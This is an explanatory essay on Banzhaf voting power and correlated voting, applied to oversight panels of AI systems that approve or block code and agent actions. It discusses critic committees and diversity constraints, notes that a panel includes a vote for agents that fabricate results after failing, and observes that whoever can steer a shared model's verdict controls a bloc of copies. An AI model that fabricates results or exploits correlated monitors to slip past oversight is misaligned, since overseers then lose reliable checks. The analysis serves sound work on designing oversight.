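# Banzhaf voting power and clusters of correlated AI systems on oversight panels

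## Voting panels, decisive votes and the Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index, which comes from voting theory, measures how often a voter could change a collective decision. Political scientists have applied it to bodies such as the US Electoral College and the Council of the European Union. An oversight panel is a newer kind of body: a set of AI systems, sometimes with humans among them, whose combined votes approve, block or stop something, such as a piece of code or an agent's next action. When similar AI systems hold several of the seats, the index is one of the two best-known tools for measuring how much power they have together over the panel's decisions.

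The number of seats a group of similar systems holds is a poor measure of its voting power. Suppose such a group holds three seats on a panel of seven that needs four yes votes. If the other four members always vote alike, the three can never change the outcome. If the three always vote alike and the other four each toss a fair coin, the three can decide the outcome seven times in eight.

### Panels that already vote

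*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung et al., 2026) describes a team of AI agents that sets up and runs computer simulations of materials. One agent writes scripts for molecular simulations, and a critic committee reviews each script before it runs. The committee consists of two separate calls to one model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Each critic reads the full history of the agent's work and casts one of four votes: Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. Malicious is for an agent that has recognised its own failure and fabricates a result. One Malicious vote fails the job. It takes one Reject vote or two Concern votes to send the script back for revision.

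Adding the committee raised Park and colleagues' share of correct scripts on a thermal-conductivity task from 72 to 95 percent, although some of that gain must come from the written feedback returned with rejected scripts rather than from the voting. The same model fills both seats, and the vote count alone cannot show whether the second critic adds an independent judgment.

GenLayer, a protocol for contracts whose outcomes depend on an AI model's reading of text or web data, uses a larger panel and an ordinary majority. One validator proposes a result, the others work through the same contract and submit encrypted votes, and anyone who disagrees with an accepted result can appeal to a new, larger set of validators. The documentation justifies this design with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent and reasonably competent voters is more likely to be right than any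 one of them. Encryption keeps validators from copying each other's votes but doesn't stop them from voting alike for other reasons, which is presumably why the design also calls for them to run different models.

Other designs add vetoes. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a proposal for AI evaluators that authorise changes to computer systems, the panel rejects a change if any evaluator with a veto votes against it or if rejections reach a set number. It approves the change if enough evaluators vote yes, and escalates everything else. In a related proposal, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), the control software may pick only validators that together satisfy a diversity constraint. So designers already suspect that similar seats are worth less than different ones. Such a constraint needs a numerical measure, and it is not obvious which one to use.

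### Weights, quotas and decisive voters

Voting theorists write rules like these as weighted voting games, in the form [q; w₁, w₂, …, wₙ]. Each of the n voters has a weight w, the number of votes it casts, and a proposal passes if the weights of the voters who say yes add up to at least q, the quota. Any set of voters is a coalition, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches the quota. Five equal critics under majority rule form the game [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The two GPT-5 critics form the game [2; 1, 1] if one ignores Concern votes and counts both Reject and Malicious as a no.

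Many vetoes fit the notation too. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, writes the rule of the UN Security Council as a quota of 39, with seven votes for each of the five permanent members and one for each of the ten others. Leave out a single permanent member and the remaining fourteen can muster only 38. (This ignores abstentions, which matter in practice.)

A voter is decisive, or critical, if changing their vote would change the outcome, given how everyone else voted. A voter's weight is an unreliable guide to how often they are decisive. Napel's opening example is a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal and no member can pass one alone, so the member with 15 percent is decisive as often as the member with 48 percent.

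A slightly larger game shows how to count. Zwillinger (2013), in *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, uses [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], with voters A, B, C and D in order of weight. Four voters can split into yes and no in 2⁴ = 16 ways:

| Voting yes | Total weight | Result | Decisive voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | fails | none |
| A | 4 | fails | B, C |
| B | 3 | fails | A |
| C | 2 | fails | A |
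| D | 1 | fails | none |
| A, B | 7 | passes | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | passes | A, C |
| A, D | 5 | fails | B, C |
| B, C | 5 | fails | A, D |
| B, D | 4 | fails | A, C |
| C, D | 3 | fails | A, B |
| A, B, C | 9 | passes | A |
| A, B, D | 8 | passes | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | passes | A, C |
| B, C, D | 6 | passes | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | passes | none |

A is decisive 10 times, B and C 6 times each, and D twice. B has 50% more votes than C but is decisive no more often. D is decisive only when B and C vote yes and A votes no, which covers two rows of the table, one for each way D can vote.

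### The measure and the index

Dividing each count by 16 gives a Banzhaf measure of 5/8 for A, 3/8 each for B and C, and 1/8 for D. A voter's measure is the probability that their vote decides the outcome if the other three each vote by tossing a fair coin.

The Banzhaf index rescales the measures so that they sum to one. Here they add up to 24/16, and dividing each by that total gives 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12. (Readers who follow Zwillinger step by step will meet 5/16 for A along the way. That figure covers only the cases in which A's yes vote carries the proposal, and leaves out those in which A's no vote sinks it. The missing factor of two cancels in the rescaling.)

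Rescaling the Banzhaf measure into the index loses information, and people have drawn wrong conclusions from the index as a result. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, give a small example. Under [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first voter is decisive only when the second and third both say yes, so the measure is 1/4, and the index is 1/3 because three voters share the power equally. If the fourth member gets a vote and the quota stays at three, the first voter is decisive whenever exactly two of the other three say yes. The measure rises to 3/8, while the index falls to 1/4. Someone looking only at the index would conclude that the extra vote had weakened the first voter, who is in fact decisive more often than before. The index is useful for comparing voters under one fixed rule, but the measure is the better guide to how often a group of AI systems could tip a decision.

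A voter's chance of being on the winning side equals one half plus half the measure, an interpretation that goes back to the British geneticist Lionel Penrose. A voter with no power is therefore still on the winning side half the time. For A, the chance is 1/2 + 5/16 = 13/16. This matches the table, where A backs six of the seven proposals that pass and opposes seven of the nine that fail.

Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who criticized weighted voting in legislatures, reinvented it in 1965. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman arrived at closely related measures and spelled out the probability assumptions behind them. Felsenthal and Machover, who recount this history, find a cruder attempt as early as the 1787 Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia. The Maryland delegate Luther Martin feared that all the representatives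 of a large state would vote as a bloc, always casting identical votes and so acting as one voter with their combined weight. In fact, party, region and economic interest divided the House far more than state lines did, so Martin could not have predicted well which representatives would vote together from the states they shared.

The main alternative to the Banzhaf index is the Shapley–Shubik index of 1954. It measures a voter's power as the probability that their vote brings the total up to the quota when voters join the yes side one at a time in random order. The two indices give the same four fractions in [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], but they differ in many games.

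### Two assumptions about how members vote

All these figures treat the sixteen rows of the table as equally likely. This requires that each voter says yes with probability one half and that votes are statistically independent, so that B's vote carries no information about C's. Napel states these two assumptions separately. Either can fail while the other holds, and the resulting errors differ.

Suppose all four members approve 90% of proposals, still voting independently. Most proposals now pass with more votes than they need. A is decisive when B, C and D together cast two to five votes in favor, and the probability of this falls from 0.625 to 0.261.

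Now suppose the coins are fair again but the votes are not independent, because B, C and D are copies of one model and always vote alike. Each copy still votes yes with probability one half, so anyone who examined only one would see nothing unusual. But together the copies supply either six votes or none, so they decide every outcome, and A's chance of being decisive falls from 5/8 to zero. A seat-by-seat calculation would still give A 5/8 and the copies 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, wrongly making A look like the most powerful member of the panel.

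Defenders of the two assumptions know that real votes are not independent coin flips. They want to measure the voting rule itself, regardless of who sits on the panel. A large part of the disagreement over AI panels is about whether such a measure is useful once the panel's members are known.

### Agreement and correlation

Three copies that never disagree are an extreme case, and pairwise correlation measures the cases between that and independence. Suppose two judges each approve 50 of the same 100 proposals. If their votes are independent, they should both approve about 25 and both reject about 25, agreeing on about 50. Suppose they instead approve 40 together and reject 40 together. For two judges with the same approval rate r, the correlation is (p − r²) / [r(1 − r)], where p is the share of proposals both approve. Here that is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6. The correlation is 0 for independent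 votes, 1 for votes that always match, and negative for judges who tend to oppose each other.

The percentage of cases on which two judges agree is no substitute for the correlation between their votes, especially on panels that approve most proposals. Two independent judges who each approve 90 proposals in 100 will agree on about 82 of them (81 approvals and one rejection), even though their votes are uncorrelated.

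A single vote reveals even less. UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) reports on a mock trial at the University of North Carolina's law school in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury. They unanimously acquitted a teenager of robbery, although the judge in the real case had convicted. The jurors may have agreed because they are similar systems, but three fair coin tosses also match one time in four. The jurors had also deliberated together before voting, which can produce unanimity even among people with nothing in common. Only votes on many cases could separate these explanations.

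High correlation is not necessarily a fault, because two judges who are always right also vote identically. Error correlation, the tendency to be wrong on the same cases, is the damaging kind, and there is reason to expect it on AI panels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that model instances may share training data, prompts and retrieved context. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that repeated samples of one model were close to clones.

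### Five views of what to measure

The Banzhaf measure is easy to apply to separate voters and to blocs. A cluster is a group of AI systems whose votes are correlated but not always identical, so it is neither a set of separate voters nor a bloc. There are at least five views on what we should measure for a cluster.

One view is that power depends only on the voting rule, so the habits of whoever fills the seats don't enter the calculation. Zwillinger would instead build partial loyalty into the index by giving each member of a team some probability of voting as the team's leader wishes. Others, more empirical, think power must be estimated from how members actually vote, including lopsided approval rates and correlations. Still others doubt that the single voter is the right unit, and assign influence to groups or to whatever caused the members to vote as they did. Many who build AI panels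 would say that shared errors matter more than power, because a panel whose members all miss the same flaw will approve a bad action however evenly the rule spreads the ability to stop it.

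## The view that power follows from the voting rule alone

The political scientist Dan Felsenthal and the mathematician Moshé Machover are the best-known defenders of this view. In 1999, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued that power indices had no place in the study of the European Union, partly because the indices ignore what governments want and which of them tend to side with each other. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), Felsenthal and Machover agreed that the indices ignore this information but argued that they should.

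### Coin flips as an expression of ignorance

Felsenthal and Machover take the point of view of the person who has to write the voting rule. The rule of the EU's Council of Ministers is meant to outlast the governments that sit there, and those governments will change their policies and allies even while in office. Britain and Spain can disagree about fishing and agree on the next item. Weights fitted to this year's alliances would soon be out of date. Felsenthal and Machover therefore treat the rule as an "empty shell" and ask how much influence it gives to whoever occupies each seat.

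This argument carries over fairly well to AI panels, because an operator may replace the models on a panel several times without changing the quota. GenLayer brings in a new set of validators on appeal, so whoever sets the quota cannot know exactly which validators will vote.

Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the same coin-flip model and explains that it assumes no information about how members will vote, not that they vote at random. Felsenthal and Machover support this with a proof that uses a model by Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt, who also took part in the 1999 debate. Voters in this model have real preferences. Each voter's preferred policy is a point in a space, as are the proposal and the status quo, and the voter backs whichever of those two is nearer. A voter's power is how much closer outcomes land to their preferred point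 than they would for someone with no vote.

Suppose an observer does not know where any of these points lie and treats them all as independent random draws from a symmetric space such as a circle. To this observer, each voter is equally likely to back the proposal or the status quo, independently of the others. Felsenthal and Machover show that power in this model equals the Banzhaf measure times a constant that depends only on the shape of the space.

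The proof is persuasive about the fair coin but less so about independence, which the observer has assumed. Someone who knows nothing about a committee might equally suppose that its members respond to each proposal in a similar way. The mathematician Philip Straffin modelled this by giving each proposal an unknown appeal p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and having every member vote for it with probability p. Each vote is still a fair coin, but any two votes now have a correlation of 1/3. In a seven-member majority vote, a member's chance of being decisive falls from 5/16 to 1/7, which is the member's Shapley–Shubik index. Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, objects that Straffin's voters behave as clones, so the model no longer expresses total ignorance. That objection seems right for a parliament, but less obviously so for a panel on which every member is a large language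 model.

### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover also think people use "voting power" for two different things. One, which they call I-power, is influence, a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. The other, P-power, is a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, as when parties that form a government share out the ministries.

A voter who cares about influence votes on the merits of the proposal, and the result affects everybody however they voted. There is nothing to bargain over, so this notion of power makes sense even under a secret ballot. When the winners divide a prize, voters have to make deals, and voting has to be open so that the winners know who voted as agreed. Felsenthal and Machover hold that any serious attempt to measure influence from the rule alone leads to the Banzhaf measure or a close relative. They regard the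 Shapley–Shubik index as the leading candidate for measuring power over prizes, though they don't think anyone has a fully convincing theory of how bargaining among many parties ends.

Machover shows why the difference matters with two seven-member bodies, one that needs all seven votes to pass a proposal and one that needs four. A member's share of the power is one seventh in both, but the Banzhaf measure is 1/64 under unanimity and 5/16 under majority rule, twenty times as much. (A member who expects to disagree with everyone else may still prefer unanimity. Machover calls this the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome.)

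Power on an oversight panel is influence over the panel's decisions. When two critics approve a simulation script, they have no reward to divide, and a bad script is equally bad whoever voted for it. This favors the Banzhaf measure over indices that treat power as a fixed sum, and affects how we should judge groups of voters.

### Fusing a group into one voter

On this view, the calculation treats a group as a unit only if its members are bound to vote together. The theorist then merges them into a bloc and leaves the quota and all other weights the same.

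The political scientists Lane and Mæland calculated what would happen if Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece voted as a bloc in the then fifteen-member Council. The four countries' separate Banzhaf indices added up to 0.322, but the bloc's index was only 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis thought this was absurd, because they saw no reason for governments to form a bloc that would lose them power.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, answer that these are the wrong numbers. The bloc's index falls partly because the bloc also makes some other countries more influential. Its Banzhaf measure is 0.356, against a total of 0.325 for the four countries separately. Even that comparison is unreliable, because two countries can be decisive on the same vote, and adding their chances counts such votes twice. Influence also can't be divided among a bloc's members. Each country should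 ask whether it has more influence over the final outcome through the bloc than it had alone.

The answer depends on how the bloc makes up its mind. If the members take an internal vote first, a member is decisive overall only when they are decisive inside the bloc and the bloc is decisive outside it. The first event depends only on the bloc's members and the second only on everyone else, so under the coin-flip assumption we can multiply:

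member's measure = measure in the internal vote × measure of the bloc

In a panel of six voters with one vote each and a quota of four, each voter has a Banzhaf measure of 5/16. If three of them form a bloc, the game becomes [4; 3, 1, 1, 1] and the bloc's measure is 7/8. If the bloc decides by internal majority, each member is decisive inside it half the time, so their overall measure rises to 7/16, while each outsider's falls to 1/8. If the bloc instead supports a proposal only when all three members agree, each member's measure is 1/4 × 7/8 = 7/32, which is lower than the 5/16 they had without a bloc. Each outsider's measure then drops to 1/32, because the outsiders need the bloc's votes to pass anything and the bloc votes yes only one time in eight, even though each of its members votes yes half the time.

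The four Mediterranean countries would all gain under an internal rule requiring three of their four votes. Each would have a measure of voting power of 0.133, up from 0.113 for Italy and 0.059 for Greece. But Felsenthal and Machover prove that a bloc of two never benefits both members. They also construct a bloc of one heavy and two light voters whose measure exceeds the sum of its members' measures, yet every internal rule leaves at least one of the three worse off.

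These are all voluntary alliances. Felsenthal and Machover separately treat annexation, in which one voter takes over the votes of others, as when a shareholder buys more shares. Annexation never lowers the annexer's measure, and when one voter annexes a single other, the new measure is the sum of their two measures. Copies of one AI model are closer to annexation, since they hold no internal vote. If the copies always agree, anyone who can determine the model's verdict controls the whole bloc.

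### The best size for a bloc

A larger bloc decides more outcomes but gives each member less influence over how the bloc votes. Leech and Leech (2004), in *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, calculated this trade-off for a legislature of 100 members with a quota of 51, in which the members of one bloc all vote as their internal majority decides and everyone else votes independently. With no bloc, each member's Banzhaf measure is about 0.08. A bloc member's measure peaks at 0.188 when the bloc has 13 members, and a bloc of that size is decisive about 83% of the time. Once the bloc has more than about 20 members, an outsider's chance of being decisive is practically zero.

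Gelman derived a general version. For a bloc of m members in a large body of n voters, a member's measure is approximately

√(2/πm) × [2Φ(m/√n) − 1],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first factor is the member's influence inside the bloc, and it shrinks as the bloc grows. The second is the bloc's influence outside, which grows quickly at first and then levels off near 1. The product is largest when m is about 1.4√n. For 100 voters this gives 14, close to the 13 that Leech and Leech found by direct calculation.

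Gelman also compared four ways of organising nine equal voters under majority rule:

| Arrangement | Measure of a bloc member | Measure of an outsider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

Forming a bloc increases its members' voting power, but outsiders lose more in total than the members gain. If everyone responds by joining a bloc of three, they all end up with less power than they had at the start. Gelman calls this a prisoner's dilemma, though an odd one because the selfish choice is to cooperate with your neighbors.

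The average falls because a bloc can let a minority win. In the second-to-last row, three members of the bloc of five can outvote their two partners, and the bloc's five votes then beat the four outsiders, so three voters can defeat the other six. Simple majority rule never lets a minority win, so it puts as many voters as possible on the winning side. When votes are fair coin flips, a voter's measure increases with their chance of being on that side.

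When Leech and Leech put one bloc of 40 in their legislature and let a second grow until it was a serious rival, independents became more powerful than the members of either bloc. The two blocs largely cancel each other out, and a member of either has little say within it. On a panel split between two model families, the one unrelated member might similarly have more power than any member of either family.

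The gains in these results go to people who disagree among themselves but have agreed to vote together, so they don't carry over to a cluster of similar AI systems. Gelman finds that members of a large group of like-minded voters gain no individual power from forming a bloc, since their internal votes are rarely close. In a bloc of identical copies, no single copy is ever decisive. The losses to outsiders carry over much better, because they depend on how the bloc votes, not on how it reached its decision.

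### A priori unions

Fusing a group into a single voter hides how power is distributed among its members. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a method that keeps the members distinct. Owen divides the voters in advance into "a priori unions" and imagines bargaining in two stages. The unions first bargain with one another, each acting as a single player. The members of each union then divide what it has won, and a subset of members can claim more if it could have won by joining other unions without the rest of its own. Owen applied this method first to the Shapley–Shubik index and later to the Banzhaf index. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, extend the method to an index by Felsenthal that assumes only winning coalitions with the fewest possible members will form.

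Their example is the International Monetary Fund, where countries vote individually on the Board of Governors but through 25 constituencies on the Executive Board. With a 50% quota, Canada's index falls from 0.022 on the Board of Governors to zero on the Executive Board, while Spain's rises from 0.014 to 0.032. France's falls from 0.108 to 0.036 purely because other countries have grouped together, since France is a constituency by itself. Members of the same constituency can also have different values, such as 0.012 for the Netherlands and 0.002 for Montenegro. But this index measures shares of a prize, which an oversight panel doesn't have. It also places each member fully in one union, so it can't represent two members agreeing 80% of the time.

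### Machine-learning classifiers as voters

Machine-learning researchers also want to know what each voter contributes. In an ensemble, the voters are classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input, and their most common answer becomes the output. In October 2026, Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis published *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, which gives fast methods for computing exact Banzhaf and Shapley values for such ensembles.

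They consider every smaller ensemble one could make from the same classifiers. For a given input, an ensemble scores 1 if its most common answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and an ensemble tied between the right answer and others gets partial credit. A classifier's Banzhaf value is the average change in score when it joins, over all possible sets of the others. With n classifiers and two labels, n₊ of them right and n₋ wrong, this comes to

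[C(n, n₋) + 1] / 2ⁿ for each classifier that is right, and
−[C(n, n₊) − 1] / 2ⁿ for each that is wrong,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If three of five classifiers are right, each of those gets 11/32 and each of the other two gets −9/32. If all five are right, each gets only 1/16, because adding one more correct vote rarely changes anything. Sarpe and colleagues then average over a set of test inputs. For two labels their formulas took less than a second even on their largest datasets, where methods based on random sampling needed hundreds or thousands of seconds.

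This method keeps the arithmetic of the rule-only view but replaces coin-flip votes with each classifier's actual answers. It also requires someone to know the correct answers. The coin flips instead decide membership, so each of the other classifiers is in or out of the ensemble with probability one half. Sarpe and colleagues explain that indices which range over all possible votes would be useless for their purpose, since under an unweighted rule every classifier would get the same value. The strict view has the same limitation for AI panels, where seats usually carry equal weight and the interesting differences are between the models in them.

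One of their experiments resembles a panel of near-copies. They gave CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 22 different prompt templates and treated each template as a voter. They ranked the templates by Banzhaf or Shapley value on half the images, then tested ensembles of the top-ranked templates on the other half. The best ensembles had at most 17 members, so some of the 22 votes lowered accuracy. Choosing templates by power index did at least as well as choosing them by individual accuracy. However, the values don't show which classifiers are duplicates. Two identical classifiers always receive identical values, but on any single input with two possible labels, every correct classifier gets the same credit, whether or not it is a copy of another.

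### What the designer already knows

The ignorance argument applies poorly to AI panels. Felsenthal and Machover set affinities aside because alliances between governments are temporary and hard to foresee. But the designer of an AI panel can often read in a configuration file that three of its seven seats run the same model. This is like knowing that one shareholder owns three of the accounts, so the designer has no good reason to ignore it when calculating power.

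A defender of the view can reply that if the three seats are certain to vote together, the panel has five voters, not seven, and the designer should fuse the copies before calculating anything. This corrects the description of the panel and doesn't require forecasting how the fused voter will vote. I think this is the right answer for exact copies that receive the same input and produce output without randomness. It may also be good enough for the repeated samples of one model that Li and Hai found to be close to clones.

 

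The reply fails when the copies agree only some of the time, as they will if they have different prompts, see different evidence or sample their answers at random. Suppose the seven-seat panel needs four yes votes, and the three copies split two to one on 30% of proposals, with yes and no equally likely throughout. Any two copies then agree on 80% of proposals, a correlation of 0.6. The other four members vote independently. When the copies are unanimous, an outsider is decisive only if the other three outsiders all oppose them, which has probability 1/8. When the copies split, the probability is 3/8. An outsider's overall chance of being decisive is therefore

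0.7 × 1/8 + 0.3 × 3/8 = 0.20.

Treating all seven seats as separate voters gives the outsider a power of 0.31, and fusing the copies gives 0.125. The first figure is more than 50% above the true one, and the second is more than a third below it. If a designer fuses any systems whose correlation exceeds a cutoff, a tiny change in correlation near that cutoff would move the outsider's calculated power from one figure to the other. A cutoff also may not produce clear groups. If models A and B exceed it, and so do B and C, but A and C do not, the designer has to either fuse all three or separate a pair that should be fused.

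This would not surprise Felsenthal and Machover, who assign partial affinities to the study of actual voting power. They call that study important and want to build it on top of the rule-only theory, with the Banzhaf measure as a benchmark. The spatial model they used in their proof can represent any pattern of agreement if one drops the assumption that voters' preferences are independent, but someone has to supply the pattern, and the results depend heavily on it. In 2000 they wrote that nobody had yet found a practical way to measure actual voting power.

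## The view that partial loyalty can be built into the index

Zwillinger proposed an extension of the Banzhaf index for calculating the power of a group whose members agree only some of the time. It lets a voter cast only some of its votes, and lets the members of a team follow their leader most of the time instead of always. Parliaments need a similar extension. *Voting in the European Union*, an analysis of the EU's voting rules, points out that the standard Banzhaf model ignores differences in discipline between the deputies of different parties.

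The extension gives sensible results for a cluster that is equally likely to vote either way, but strange results for a cluster whose vote is easy to predict. Zwillinger's paper also contains a few errors that matter to anyone applying the extension to AI systems.

### Votes as polynomials

In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], member A casts either four votes or none. Zwillinger writes this as the polynomial 1/2 + (1/2)x⁴, where each exponent is a number of votes and its coefficient is the probability that A casts that many. The polynomials for B, C and D are 1/2 + (1/2)x³, 1/2 + (1/2)x² and 1/2 + (1/2)x.

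Multiplying polynomials adds the exponents and multiplies the coefficients, which is just what one does to add up independent votes. The product for B, C and D is

(1/8)(1 + x + x² + 2x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶).

B, C and D therefore cast exactly three votes with probability 2/8, because this can happen in two ways, either when B alone says yes or when only C and D do. Others had long used such polynomials to count coalitions. Zwillinger instead made the coefficients probabilities, which can be unequal and can cover votes that are not all-or-nothing.

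Zwillinger's example gives A the polynomial

1/10 + (4/10)x² + (3/10)x³ + (2/10)x⁴.

One could think of A as a delegation of four people who don't always agree. It casts none of its four votes 10% of the time, two 40% of the time, three 30% and all four 20%. The other members still vote yes or no independently, with equal probability.

Now suppose the others have cast Z votes for a proposal, which is too few to pass it. Let v be the probability that A's votes bring the total up to six. If v is close to 0 or 1, everyone can guess what A's votes will do to the proposal. Zwillinger defines the share of A's votes that is "in play" as the smaller of v and 1 − v:

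| Votes from B, C and D (Z) | Probability of Z | Votes A must add | v | In play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2/8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A can't get the proposal passed with fewer than two votes from the others, and with six it passes without A's support. The last column gives the coefficients of what Zwillinger calls the influence polynomial, 0.2x² + 0.5x³ + 0.1x⁴ + 0.1x⁵. A's influence is the sum of each coefficient times the probability of the matching value of Z, which comes to 7/40.

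The same steps give 13/40 for B, 6/40 for C and 4/40 for D. The four powers add up to 30/40, so the rescaled powers are 7/30, 13/30, 6/30 and 4/30.

B now has almost twice as much power as A, although A casts 2.5 votes on average, up from 2 when A tossed a coin. When A casts only some of its votes, it often leaves the total between three and five, where B's three votes decide the outcome. This raises B's chance of being decisive from 3/8 to 13/20 and explains part of the gap. The rest comes from the last two rows of the table, where A supplies the one or two missing votes nine times in ten, which the method counts as almost no influence.

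The extension agrees with the standard theory in the case that theory covers, where every member casts all or none of their votes with equal probability. In that case, v is always 0 or 1/2, each member's influence is half their Banzhaf measure, and rescaling gives the ordinary index.

In a simpler variant that isolates the effect of being predictable, A casts all four votes with probability p and none otherwise, while the others toss coins. A's influence is 5/8 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. Its share of the power is 5/12 at p = 1/2, 0.11 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 1. A's chance of being decisive in the ordinary sense is 5/8 for every p, because it depends only on the other three.

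### Teams with a leader

To model a group, Zwillinger gives it a leader, who wants the team to vote yes with probability L. Each member then votes as the leader wishes with probability p, the team's cohesion, and does the opposite with probability 1 − p. The members make these choices independently of each other. For a team of n members with one vote each, the polynomial is

L[(1 − p) + px]ⁿ + (1 − L)[p + (1 − p)x]ⁿ.

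The first term covers the cases in which the leader wants yes, and the second covers the rest. When p = 1, only xⁿ and the constant are left, so the team is a bloc with n votes. When p = 1/2, the two brackets are identical, so the leader has no effect and the n members vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no. When p = 0, the members always defy the leader, so the team is again a bloc with n votes.

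A cluster of AI systems has no leader in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalent is probably the verdict the shared model tends towards on a given case, and p is then the probability that one copy reaches that verdict despite its own prompt, evidence and random sampling. This works only if p is about the same for every case, but real copies presumably depart from the shared verdict more often on hard cases.

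The model fixes how strongly any two members' votes are correlated. Zwillinger doesn't work this out, but it takes only a few lines. A member votes yes with probability

m = Lp + (1 − L)(1 − p),

either by following a leader who wants yes or by defying one who wants no. Two members both vote yes with probability Lp² + (1 − L)(1 − p)². If their votes were independent, this would equal m². The difference between the two simplifies to L(1 − L)(2p − 1)², and dividing by the variance of a single vote gives

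correlation = L(1 − L)(2p − 1)² / [m(1 − m)].

When the leader is equally likely to want yes or no, m is one half and the correlation is (2p − 1)². A cohesion of 0.9 then gives a correlation of 0.64, and a cohesion of 0.75 gives 0.25. If the leader wants yes 90% of the time, the correlation at p = 0.9 drops to 0.39. If L is 0 or 1, the correlation is zero, however loyal the members are. Their votes are correlated only because they follow a leader whose wishes vary from case to case. A leader who always wants the same thing gives the members a shared bias, but one member's vote then provides no information about another's.

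The three copies discussed earlier, whose votes had a correlation of 0.6, form a team of this kind with L = 1/2 and p of about 0.89. For their seven-seat panel, Zwillinger's method gives:

| Cohesion | Correlation | Twice the cluster's influence | Cluster's share of power | Each outsider's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 0.89 | 0.6 | 0.725 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

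Doubling the influence puts it on the same scale as the Banzhaf measure, and in the last row the doubled figure equals the 7/8 that a bloc of three would have. The figures rise smoothly as the copies become more alike, without a cutoff. For a designer who expects about as many approvals as rejections, this is an improvement on choosing between treating the panel as seven voters and treating it as five.

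The first row shows that a cluster's share of power is not comparable with the sum of its members' separate shares. The individual Banzhaf indices of three members with nothing in common add up to 3/7, or 0.43. As a team with no cohesion, the same three members hold only 0.29, because the method treats them as one player and measures how unpredictable their combined total is. Zwillinger also defines the leader's power as equal to the team's, but at p = 1/2 the leader's wishes have no effect on anybody's vote, so the leader's power should be zero.

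### Where a team's power peaks

Zwillinger also replaces member A of [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] with a team of four one-vote members, and states that for any value of L the team has the most power when p = 1/2. If this were true, clusters of AI systems would lose power as they became more alike, which would be reassuring news for whoever designs the panel. But Zwillinger's own formula gives a different result:

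| Cohesion | Team's share of power, L = 1/2 | Team's share of power, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0 |

At p = 1/2, the team casts 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 votes with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The influences are 17/128 for the team and 41/128, 21/128 and 11/128 for B, C and D, so the team's share is 17/90. At p = 1 and L = 1/2, the team is identical to the original A and its share is 5/12, more than twice as much.

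Even with L = 1, the team's share peaks near p = 0.61 rather than at one half. It reaches about 0.22 there and then falls to zero.

Zwillinger adds that when p = 1/2 the team's power is greatest if L is 0 or 1. That can't be right either, because L has no effect when p = 1/2, as Zwillinger notes a page earlier. Both statements are nearly true if L and p are swapped. Power is generally highest when the leader is equally likely to want either outcome, and a team with such a leader has the most power when its members always obey or always defy the leader. So Zwillinger probably mixed up the two letters when describing the plots. The mistake is easy to miss because Zwillinger goes on to give a reason for the mistaken claim, that a team is strongest when its members are least predictable.

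### The Senate example

The paper's main application is the US Senate of 2013, where ending debate on a bill (cloture) often took 60 of the 100 votes. Zwillinger models this as [60; 53, 45, 2]. The Democrats are a team of 53, the Republicans a team of 45, and two Independents toss a single coin and vote together. Zwillinger considers only votes on which the party leaders disagree:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
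|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic leader wants cloture, Republican leader doesn't | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Republican leader wants cloture, Democratic leader doesn't | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Zwillinger finds it surprising that two Independents should have nearly as much power as either party.

In both rows each leader's wish is fixed, so L is 0 or 1 and the correlation within each party is zero. All members vote independently, and those in the same party have the same probability of voting yes. The paper's title refers to teams working together, but its largest example contains no correlated voting. Averaging over the two rows as equally likely would restore the correlation, but Zwillinger reports each row separately.

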